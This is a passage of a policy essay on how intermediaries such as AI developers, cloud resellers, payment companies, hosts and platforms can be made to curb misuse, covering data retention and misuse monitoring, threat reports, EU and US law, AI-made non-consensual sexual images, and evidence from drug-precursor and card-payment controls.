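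Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data, an arrangement called zero data retention. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models so that it could keep conversations for 30 days. The change included customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because many of them work under rules about who may see their clients' information.

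Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses them for signs of serious misuse and sends any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The scheme entered public testing in November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI has developed its own approach, Private Safety Processing, which *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* discusses alongside Anthropic's.

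Because alerts go to the customer, the scheme is a good defence against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, where the customer is the victim and wants to know, but a poor one against a dishonest customer. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting the scheme to eligible customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the scheme also creates work for regulated firms, which must now find people to deal with the alerts.

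### When another company sells the model

Many people never deal with the company that made the model they use. A bank may buy Claude through Amazon's cloud, or a shop may use a chatbot that a small software firm built on Claude. Reed and colleagues describe how this separates knowledge from control. The developer knows its model's weaknesses but not what people will do with it. The firm that adapts the model works closest to where harm would occur but is often smaller and less expert. Users, who know best what they plan to do, know the least about the model's weaknesses.

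Anthropic's policy covers all users, including the end users of other firms' products, but in practice the monitoring depends on where the customer bought access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon does not share stored conversations with the model's developer. For two of the Claude models it sells, however, Google requires customers to let Anthropic have the data.

| How the customer gets Claude | What is stored | Who may review an alert | Does Anthropic get the data? |
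|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | All conversations with Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days | Amazon's staff | No |
| Google Cloud | All conversations with Mythos and Fable models, for up to 30 days | Google's staff | Yes, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Recent conversations, in the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff | Its software analyses them, but no employee needs to read them |

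Amazon's rule is better for privacy, because fewer companies see the conversations. But if a phisher split a job between Amazon and Google, neither would see all of it, and Anthropic would see only Google's part. Amazon also lets customers who are eligible for Anthropic's new scheme keep zero retention until the end of 2026, so nobody can yet search those customers' conversations for patterns over time.

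Google's terms show how fast these rules change. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September study of how to govern AI models in use, lists 60 days of logging for models that Google designates as advanced, based on documents dated May. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 30 July, sets the limit at 30 days. Customers must accept the addendum before using these models, and resellers must impose equivalent terms on their own customers. For ordinary models, Google logs only suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days.

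Filtering varies just as much. Ansari found that Amazon sells an adjustable filter as an extra, Google lets customers choose how strictly to block several kinds of content, and OpenAI provides a free checking service that the customer's software has to call. Anthropic filters on its own servers. How much filtering an end user encounters can therefore depend on settings that a small software firm chose.

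A firm with thousands of users may also look like a single customer to the developer. If one of those users is a fraudster and the firm can't say which, the developer must either tolerate the fraud or cut off everyone, as the telephone regulator does when it removes a carrier from its database. The developer therefore has a strong reason to insist that such firms identify their users. Vetting through intermediaries is already possible. For example, Anthropic lets people who use Claude inside another company's coding tool apply for wider access through an enrolment link, if the tool supports it.

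Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and limiting the use of models and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial use. The list includes tracing requests to an account, limiting how many a customer can send, and switching off a running service. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable government that ran the model itself. These ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

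### What the companies report

Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. The number shows that the company enforces its rules, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the bans prevented. The company can act against users for breaking any of its terms, including by connecting from a country it does not serve. One person can also open hundreds of accounts, and a banned user may return within the hour or switch to an open-weight model.

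Companies describe the more serious cases in threat reports. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company's September 2026 report described covert campaigns in which propaganda offices, state-run media and private companies used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic then gathered its scattered rules on such campaigns into a new section of the policy. It has also described attempts at misuse ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of them made with customers' stolen login details. OpenAI counts the networks it disrupts, and in October 2025 it reported more than 40 since February 2024.

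These reports are useful because hardly anyone outside the companies can see this kind of misuse, and other companies and the police can learn from them what to look for. But they are poor evidence of how well the safeguards work. Each company decides what to investigate, what counts as a case and what to publish. It can report only what it detected, so a rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter policy. The election figure has the same weakness. In a sample of 250,000, a share of 0.002% is about five conversations, and it includes only the violations that the analysis identified.

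The companies also have mixed motives. Reporting foiled plots makes a company look vigilant and its product look powerful, while reporting plots that succeeded would expose it to lawsuits. Outside tests would give better evidence. The test orders for influenza DNA revealed more about screening than any supplier's own account could have. A regulator could test AI companies similarly, by posing as customers, applying for vetted access and sending requests that should be flagged.

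### European duties

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties in this area on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

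These duties require companies to run a sound programme, like the duties on banks and large platforms. A developer does not break the law merely because somebody used its model for fraud. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which is much more demanding and includes extensive measures to prevent misuse. Most of the practical detail is therefore in a code that industry helped to shape.

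Ansari notes that the threshold counts only training compute, although a developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer. Such a model could escape the presumption of systemic risk and still be useful to a criminal.

The Digital Services Act also raises the question of what sort of intermediary a chatbot is. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid. It resembles a search engine because it looks up websites and answers nearly any query, and it resembles a platform because users can publish "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot adapted for a particular purpose. The paper also argues that ChatGPT counts as a hosting service because it stores what users type.

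The strongest objection concerns answers that the model gives without searching the web. The Act counts a search engine's users by their exposure to "indexed" information, and a trained model has no index in the usual sense. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that a model's stored knowledge serves the same purpose, and that the law should not depend on the technique. ChatGPT exceeds the threshold of 45 million users even if these answers are not counted, because its search feature alone had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025.

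In August 2026 the Commission listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks the service creates. If custom GPTs also made ChatGPT a platform, OpenAI would have further duties, such as giving their creators a way to challenge a removal. The safe harbour for hosts fits a chatbot less well, because it protects a company from liability for what users supply, while a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model.

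Even the fullest set of these duties would only partly cover misuse, because the Act is mostly about content and its effects on the public. A phisher who gets help from ChatGPT in a private conversation publishes nothing there, and the harm occurs later, in somebody's inbox.

### American laws and lawsuits

California's frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

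Both laws target disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that helped a thousand separate fraudsters would probably not meet that definition. Both laws also let companies choose their own safeguards, so a company might comply by following a weak plan.

State attorneys general have used older laws to address everyday harms. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific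 protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

No court has yet decided these allegations, but the states have chosen a sensible legal theory. Under *Twitter v. Taamneh* and the Cox ruling, it is hard to hold a company liable for a customer's wrong if it sells the same service to everyone. A claim that OpenAI misled its own customers concerns OpenAI's conduct, so the states need not prove that it meant to help anyone do harm. Section 230 should also be a weaker defence, since it does not protect a service from liability for material it helped to create.

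### Whether to warn the police

Suppose a user spends several evenings describing an attack on a named school, and a reviewer closes the account. This stops the company's model from helping, but the user is no less dangerous, and the company can no longer see what the user is planning. Should the company have to tell the police?

American law already requires online services to report apparent images of child sexual abuse that they find, though it does not make them search. Anthropic goes further and promises in its policy to report when a child may be at imminent risk of abuse. For threats of violence, federal law generally lets a communications provider disclose messages in an emergency but does not require it to. California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to alert an authority, such as the police, when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death. One user's plan to shoot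 people would not normally count as such an incident.

The best-known precedent concerns therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. As with banks' reports, the effect of a warning depends on how the authorities respond. The psychologist had told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go.

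Supporters of a duty for AI companies can argue that the company may be the only one who knows what a user is planning. It may have seen the plan develop over weeks, in more detail than a friend or teacher would. The situation also meets Kraakman's condition of inadequate private incentives, because the company has little commercial reason to call the police. A report takes staff time, upsets customers and creates a record that could later embarrass the company if it had acted too slowly.

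Opponents can answer that a company is a much worse judge than a therapist. A therapist meets the patient, asks questions and has perhaps a few dozen patients. The company has only text from someone it has never met, who may be writing a thriller, testing the chatbot or venting after a bad day. Sending armed police to a person in a mental health crisis can end in a death. People who fear a report may stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that might have urged them to get help, or switch to an open-weight model on their own computer, where nobody would notice anything.

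The penalty matters as much as the duty. If a company faced a ruinous penalty for missing one attacker but none for filing useless reports, it would report almost everyone, as the bank does in Takáts's model.

A narrow duty to report would avoid much of this. It could apply only after a trained person had reviewed the conversation and found a credible threat of serious violence, with some sign of a target, a means or a time. The law could protect companies that made a reasonable decision in good faith, whether or not they reported, and require companies to record their reasons for a regulator to check. The law would also need to name a police unit to receive reports, including at night. Lawmakers should be wary of requiring that violence be "imminent", because someone may describe an attack months before carrying it out.

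Such a duty would be hard to apply to conversations that the company has agreed not to read. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert goes to the customer, so an employer might be the first to learn that an employee was planning an attack. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the employer must then call the police, and whether Anthropic has any duty of its own because its software raised the alert.

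## AI-made sexual images: duties spread along a chain of companies

A company that sells access to an AI model is often only one of several that could stop a misuse. For example, a single sexual image made with AI, without the consent of the person shown, can depend on half a dozen companies. Most victims are women. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union and found that such images depicted, or were associated with, 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men.

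### From a model to a picture

Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a colleague. Eight kinds of company may help him, most of them without knowing it:

1. A developer trains an image model and releases it. It could first remove sexual images from the training data.

2. A model-sharing site offers modified versions of the model, some of them adapted to produce sexual images or to imitate a particular person. It could delete them.

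3. A "nudify" app or website runs a modified model, so that the man only has to upload a photograph. It could refuse, but this is the service it sells.

4. An app store may carry the app, and could reject it.

5. An advertising company promotes the service, and could turn down the advertisements.

6. A payment company takes the man's money, and could close the seller's account.

7. Hosting, security and domain-name companies keep the website online, and could drop it.

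8. A platform spreads the finished picture, and could remove it.

Well-known companies operate at several points in this chain. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025 and found that the tools often had apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. Ten leading nudify sites together had more than 10 million visits that October.

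A person with some technical skill can skip most of the chain by downloading a model and running it at home. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore focuses mainly on developers and model-sharing sites, which it calls critical bottlenecks.

### What developers can prevent

The best evidence about developers comes from three versions of one open-weight image model. The first, released in August 2022, was trained on barely filtered web data that included pornography and images of child sexual abuse. It came with a filter to block explicit pictures, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off. In November the developer released a second version, after removing adult images from the training data. Users complained, and the developer appears to have resumed training on such images for a third version in 2023.

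Kamachee and colleagues counted how many modified versions of each model users had tagged as sexual on Civitai, a large model-sharing site. They found 37,075 based on the first model, 186 based on the second and 19,015 based on the third. They allow that changes in the models' design or in users' tastes may explain part of the difference. The figures also do not show that filtering reduced the total number of sexual images, because people who disliked the second model could keep using the first.

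The same researchers compared how often ten popular families of open-weight video models appeared in search results on six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. A few models made up a much larger share of the sexual results than of the other results. The researchers had to use sexual content in general as a proxy for non-consensual content, because searching for that directly would raise legal and ethical problems. This weakens the study, because the broader category includes pictures of consenting adults and of people who do not exist.

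None of the ten developers had reported testing whether users could retrain its model to make such images. The researchers wrote to all ten and got one brief reply.

People can also misuse a closed model if its developer lets them. xAI deliberately allowed its Grok model to produce sexual content. From late December 2025, people used Grok's image editor to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, and at the peak in January it produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. xAI also owned X, the social network where many of the pictures spread, so it controlled the model, the app and the platform and could act without waiting for any other company. X restricted some of the images after a public outcry, but NBC News reported that Grok would still make them.

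### Model-sharing sites and the pressure on Civitai

In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched two large model-sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, for seven words that people often associate with abusive models, and found more than 29,000 matches. They warn that such a word in a model's name does not prove what the model is for. The figure suggests that the sites have a lot to check, but it is not a count of abusive models.

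An Oxford Internet Institute study found 35,000 models for making synthetic sexual content, which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times, according to SWGfL's *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*.

In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, partly because of new laws and partly because of payment companies, which had no statutory duty to police the site. The news outlet 404 Media reported that a card processor had cut Civitai off, and called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of AI sexual images.

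The payment companies got one site to change its rules within weeks or months, but users responded by saving more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploading them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules also prohibited sexual content made without consent, yet some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

The ban was also limited to models of particular people, but a nudify service can work from a general sexual model and a single photograph of the victim.

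Civitai was fairly easy to pressure because it traded openly and wanted to keep accepting card payments. Sellers with more to hide can lie about their business. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) describes a group of nudify sites that disguised their business from financial and online services that ban such content. A payment company that relies on a seller's own description can be deceived, as can a bank that relies on a shell company to say who owns it.

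### The companies behind 88 websites

A study published in September 2026 examined websites that publish AI-made, non-consensual sexual images. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reports that Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale used keyword searches and Google Alerts to collect 400 web addresses. They found such images on 88 sites, then used public web-analysis tools to identify the companies that served those sites.

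Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton were the dominant providers. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives separate figures for the 38 sites dedicated to AI-made sexual images. A site can use more than one hosting service, and the tools identified 43 behind these sites, 33 of them Cloudflare's. Google had issued security certificates to 31 of the 38 sites and accounted for 20 of the 40 advertising services. Namecheap had registered 27 of the full set of 88 domains.

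These numbers show which companies were present, but not how much each could have done. Cloudflare often stands between a website and its visitors, so a tool may name Cloudflare even when the files sit on another company's server. A site that lost its security certificate could quickly get one elsewhere, while losing its advertising would cost it money. The sample was mostly images of celebrities, because the researchers needed recognisable faces to judge whether a picture was fake. Sites that target private individuals may use different suppliers.

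The companies' replies show how no company may end up taking responsibility. Google said it could not investigate without a list of the sites. WordPress said it made open-source software and did not host the sites, but Farid replied that the related company WordPress.com does provide hosting. Cloudflare, Namecheap and Proton did not respond to Cole. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) reports that when victims of a sex trafficking ring asked Cloudflare in 2023 to stop serving sites that carried videos of their abuse, Cloudflare said it had no control over the sites' content.

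But Cloudflare can stop serving a site, as it did with a neo-Nazi site in 2017 and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. Its report for the first half of 2025 lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material and no voluntary terminations of domains.

### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the main duty falls on platforms, the last companies in the chain. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made images. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to let people request the removal of such images. A platform must remove the image, and any identical copies it knows of, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

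The duty covers websites and apps that mainly carry users' content, such as social networks, messaging services and games. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. Platforms may find it hard to judge a complaint in two days. The Act also has no equivalent of the counter-notice in copyright law, so a person whose lawful picture is removed has no set procedure for getting it restored.

The FTC soon applied the Act further up the chain, warning 12 nudify websites that they faced legal action unless they complied, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its letters, the FTC treated the sites as covered platforms that had failed to provide a removal process. This may give the agency a way to fine them, but removal on request is a poor remedy for a nudify service, because the customer can download the picture within minutes and the victim may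 not know it exists.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on what the study calls "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudify tool. A gateway page may itself contain only lawful material, so a harmful page may have nothing on it to remove.

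Removal can also be incomplete. More than a month after the authorities seized one large deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 of its records through Google. A victim also has to find each image and work out how to report it. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026) describes platforms' reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

### Liability for the makers of models and nudify tools

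Several governments have tried to act before an image exists, under quite different standards of liability.

Arkansas uses a test close to negligence. Under a law of April 2025, the state's attorney general can sue the developer of an image model used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". A developer that had filtered its training data and tested modified versions of its model would have a good defence, but one that had done neither could be liable even if it never intended the misuse.

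Intent matters in German criminal law. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) asked who would be guilty if a user made child sexual abuse images with an AI model. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars applied existing law to scenarios that computer scientists had designed. The scenarios varied in features such as the model's purpose, its content moderation and whether users could share results through the service.

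The study concluded that the user would normally be the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model could be guilty of assisting. That person could be an independent developer, a researcher or, because German law does not hold companies criminally liable, a company's legal representative. Conditional intent can be enough, which means that the person sees a crime as a real possibility and accepts it. This is broader than the intent that the Cox ruling requires in American copyright cases, but carelessness alone would not be enough. The study is an expert interpretation of the law, and a court might disagree.

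Britain has made it a crime to create such images as well as to share them. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, also included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence targets specialised tools, so it would be unlikely to apply to the developer of an ordinary image model.

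Minnesota went furthest by banning nudification technology itself, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026, days after xAI sued to block it on free speech grounds. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. An appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported on 2 October.

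Masnick (2026), who condemns nudify apps, thinks the law far too broad. Making a sexual image of a consenting adult takes nearly the same technical ability as making one of a person who has not agreed, and American law may protect the first as speech. A rule about the tool cannot easily separate the two, but a rule about a particular picture can depend on whether the person in it consented.

The European Union has also prepared a ban on nudifier apps in its Digital Omnibus on AI. Shultz and colleagues want it to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models too. They would also require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check their customers, with liability for "failure to prevent" abuse. Britain already uses this kind of liability for bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent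 that. A payment company under a similar rule would need to show that it had made a serious effort to find out what its customers were selling.

### Precision, force and waiting

The platform can act most precisely, because it can delete one picture and leave everything else alone. But by then people have seen the picture and may have copied it. A nudify service could act just as precisely and much earlier, because it receives the photograph before it makes the image, but refusing to make such images would end its business.

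Payment and infrastructure companies have the most power over a website that is already running, because they can cut off its income or take it offline. But their action is also much cruder, since 50 of the 88 sites in the study were not dedicated to AI-made abuse, and dropping them would have removed other material too. The developer of an open-weight model has even wider influence, but only before releasing it.

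Companies that can act only against a whole site have a respectable reason to wait for those that can remove a single picture, and waiting also lets them keep a paying customer. A host can say that the site should remove the picture, but the site's operator may be anonymous and abroad. The payment company can say that nobody has told it what the site sells. If all of them wait, the victim has to write to each in turn.

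Acting on weak evidence would also be harmful. About 300 of the 400 addresses the researchers first collected did not qualify, including gambling, travel and cooking sites that had used the keywords to rank higher in searches. A provider that blocked every site matching the keywords would have been wrong about three times in four.

Morgan proposes that providers work with charities and governments on a shared list of verified sites. The host, the registrar and the advertising company could then all rely on one careful check, and none of them could claim not to know about a listed site. But a shared list would make errors more serious, because a lawful site listed by mistake could lose its host, domain and income on the same day. The list would therefore need a fast appeal to someone who could correct it for every company at once.

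## When duties on intermediaries reduce misuse

A company can fully comply with a duty without preventing any harm. Reports filed and accounts closed are outputs, while an outcome is a change in the harm itself, such as less money lost to fraud.

Duties on intermediaries are more likely to reduce misuse when there are few suppliers, the intermediary can recognise misuse in time to stop it, wrongdoers have few substitutes, and the intermediary finds out whether its suspicions were right. Some of the best evidence on these conditions comes from two other markets, those for chemicals used to make illegal drugs and for card payments to dishonest online sellers.

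### Few suppliers

In mid-1995 the American government shut down two companies that supplied methamphetamine producers with precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines halved, admissions for drug treatment fell by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for cocaine, heroin and marijuana did not change, so a general decline in drug use is unlikely to explain the results.

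The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. But even a temporary shortage can prevent a lot of harm. If hospitals had been admitting 1,000 people a month, and admissions halved and then recovered steadily over 18 months, there would be about 4,500 fewer admissions.

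The closures had such a large effect because a few companies provided much of the supply. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor controls and judged 14 of the controls effective. Both closures of companies that had diverted chemicals to drug makers worked, as did 5 of the 10 rules for wholesalers but only 7 of the 25 rules for retailers such as pharmacies.

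These counts are only a rough guide. The review treats some state laws as effective because they reduced the number of drug laboratories, even where drug use did not change. It also credits both the 1995 closures and a federal regulation from the same year with similar falls in Californian hospital admissions, so it may have counted one shortage twice.

How well duties on intermediaries reduce misuse depends on how many suppliers a wrongdoer can actually use. There are thousands of telephone companies, but if 25 carry most illegal calls, regulators can concentrate on those 25. Focusing on a few sellers is not enough for DNA, because an attacker needs only one careless seller.

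### Misuse that a company can recognise

Online gambling shows how a company can recognise a type of business without knowing whether it is legal. *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* (MacCarthy, 2010) describes how the card networks gave every merchant a four-digit code for its line of business. The code for gambling was 7995, so an American bank could decline any online payment that carried it. But the same code covered some online bets that were arguably legal, such as certain bets on horse races.

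Gambling sites could also avoid the block by using the code for, say, a T-shirt shop. To catch them, the networks' staff had to place test bets by hand, trace each payment and contact the site's bank. MacCarthy, a former Visa executive, concluded that the blocking worked, and noted that British online gambling companies lost $7.6 billion in market value shortly after Congress passed a blocking law in 2006. That loss is evidence of what investors expected but does not measure how much Americans gambled.

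Recognition is much harder when misuse is rare. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrongdoers and wrongly flags 1% of lawful customers. A company could apply it to everyone or only to customers above some threshold of size:

| | All customers | Customers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongdoers among them | 10 | 5 |
| Wrongdoers flagged, on average | 9 | 4.5 |
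| Lawful customers flagged | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.09% | 31% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but a larger share of its flags are correct above the threshold because wrongdoers make up one in 200 of the large customers and only one in 100,000 of all customers. For 31% of flags to be correct among a million customers, the check could wrongly flag only about 20 lawful people, which would require an error rate 500 times lower.

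A company can investigate 15 flags properly. With 10,000, it will probably either ignore most of them or drop the customers without asking.

The disadvantage of a threshold is that nobody checks the customers below it. If the 1,000 large customers are part of the million, the other five wrongdoers escape, and the company catches 4.5 of the ten on average instead of nine. A threshold makes sense only if the worst harm requires a large purchase. Training a leading AI model requires one, but fraud with an open-weight model may need only a few rented chips. Thresholds also encourage customers to split their purchases to stay below the limit.

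A company can also check flagged customers again. If a second, independent check is as accurate as the first, it will leave 100 lawful customers and about 8 of the 10 wrongdoers still flagged. A third will leave one lawful customer and about 7 wrongdoers. DNA companies do something like this when they screen the sequence and then call the customer's university. The later checks must use new information, because two programs that read the same message tend to make the same mistakes.

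How many false flags are worth accepting depends on how much harm a missed case could do. A telephone company that blocked 90% of scam calls would do a great deal of good, but a DNA company that caught 90% of attempts to buy a pandemic virus might still fail disastrously, because a single missed order could start a pandemic.

### Few substitutes

Most methamphetamine makers used ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of these medicines by limiting how much a customer could buy, and most of them also made buyers show identification. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

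The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and, the researchers estimated, domestic production by about 25%. But the researchers found no evidence that prices rose or that use fell, as measured through drug tests of workers and hospital patients. Arrests did not change either. People had apparently switched to methamphetamine made elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at around the same time. Closing laboratories was still useful because they produce toxic waste. When Mississippi began to require a prescription for these medicines, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker similarly found fewer small laboratories but no sign of a change in price.

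A later study by Freylejer and Orr, described by Giommoni and colleagues, estimated the size of this displacement. It found that the controls at least doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that extra imports cancelled 62–83% of the effect on price, leaving a rise of 30–55%. This conflicts with what Dobkin and colleagues found about price, but both studies suggest that imports made up for much of the lost production.

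Displacement can also give organised criminals a larger role in a trade. The Czech Republic had many small methamphetamine producers when it tightened its precursor controls in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (2020) found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but found that organised criminals and foreign nationals became more involved in the market.

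The effects of controls can last longer where wrongdoers have fewer alternatives. In 2006 the United States restricted sodium permanganate, a chemical used in making cocaine. The price of cocaine then doubled, the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, and there was little recovery in up to eight years of data. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine makers have fewer substitute chemicals than methamphetamine makers and cannot move production as easily. But it is hard to rule out other causes when a whole country changes its rules at once, and the review found a high risk of this problem in 7 of its 26 studies.

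In *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability*, Mann and Belzley (2005) argued that the law should place responsibility for online harm on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. This is often an intermediary, because it can monitor its users cheaply. Payment companies seemed especially suitable because a few of them dominate the market, so a seller who loses access to one has few other ways to take payments. Mann and Belzley expected duties to achieve much less where people could deal with each other directly, as in file sharing.

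McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested the argument about payments in *Priceless* by repeatedly buying from online sellers of counterfeit software and unlicensed medicines and tracing which bank handled each payment. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that three banks served the sites advertised in more than 95% of spam emails for such goods. A seller could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank could take weeks, and the old bank might keep hundreds of thousands of dollars it had held back to cover refunds.

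Companies whose brands the sellers were copying complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close the sellers' accounts. Of the 48 accounts that went out of use after complaints, 33 belonged to sellers who made their next sale through a different bank, and only 10 (21%) to sellers who completed no further sales. The share with no further sales was only slightly lower, at 18%, among accounts that disappeared without a complaint. Complaints therefore usually made sellers switch banks, which was expensive for them, but did not usually put them out of business.

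Counterfeit software was the exception. One large software manufacturer pursued every group of sellers and complained about each new account. Banks had no reason to accept a client whose account would soon bring another complaint, and many of the sellers closed. Online pharmacies were richer and more numerous, and the campaign against them was less thorough. They disguised their payments as sales of cosmetics or groceries, and some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators. The document checks also drove away customers, and one person who advertised for a pharmacy said only about 10% of orders were going through.

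These results support Mann and Belzley's argument in cases where someone keeps complaining. They may apply less today, because cryptocurrency is much easier to use than it was in 2012, when counterfeit software sellers tried to switch to Bitcoin and failed.

Mann and Belzley doubted that new liability would help against phishing, because companies already seemed to have good commercial reasons to fight it. That reasoning is plausible for a bank that has to refund stolen payments, but not for a telephone company that earns money from scam calls.

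### Feedback on suspicions

Banks receive unusually good feedback about card fraud. A customer who sees a strange charge disputes it, and the seller's bank may have to cover the refund if the seller has disappeared. That bank learns which sellers were dishonest and has a financial reason to improve its checks.

Money laundering produces almost no such feedback. The customer doesn't complain, and the bank rarely learns whether its report helped to convict anyone. An AI company that closes an account may never know whether the user was committing fraud or writing fiction about it. A company without this feedback cannot tell whether its check wrongly flags 1% or 10% of lawful customers, so it may tighten its rules when it should loosen them.

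Sometimes an intermediary lacks knowledge that another party has. In a passage that MacCarthy quotes, Mann and Belzley observe that eBay is better than the jeweller Tiffany at searching eBay's listings, but that Tiffany is probably better at recognising a fake Tiffany product. A complaint system can combine the two kinds of knowledge. But someone still has to check the complaints, because they can be mistaken, as some copyright notices are.

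Test purchases, such as the influenza DNA orders and the card networks' test bets, are more reliable because the tester knows the right answer in advance. A regulator should also send lawful but unusual orders, because a company can pass a test of only suspicious orders by refusing every unusual order.

### The cases compared

The ratings in this table are rough, and several would change if the law covered more suppliers.

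| Where the duty falls | Few suppliers? | Recognisable misuse? | Few substitutes? | Feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, for money laundering | No | Sometimes, from patterns of payments | No | Little |
| Telephone companies, for scam calls | No, but a few carry most illegal calls | Partly, from calling patterns | No | Some, from tracing calls |
| Online platforms | A few large ones and many small ones | Depends on the content | No | Some, from complaints and appeals |
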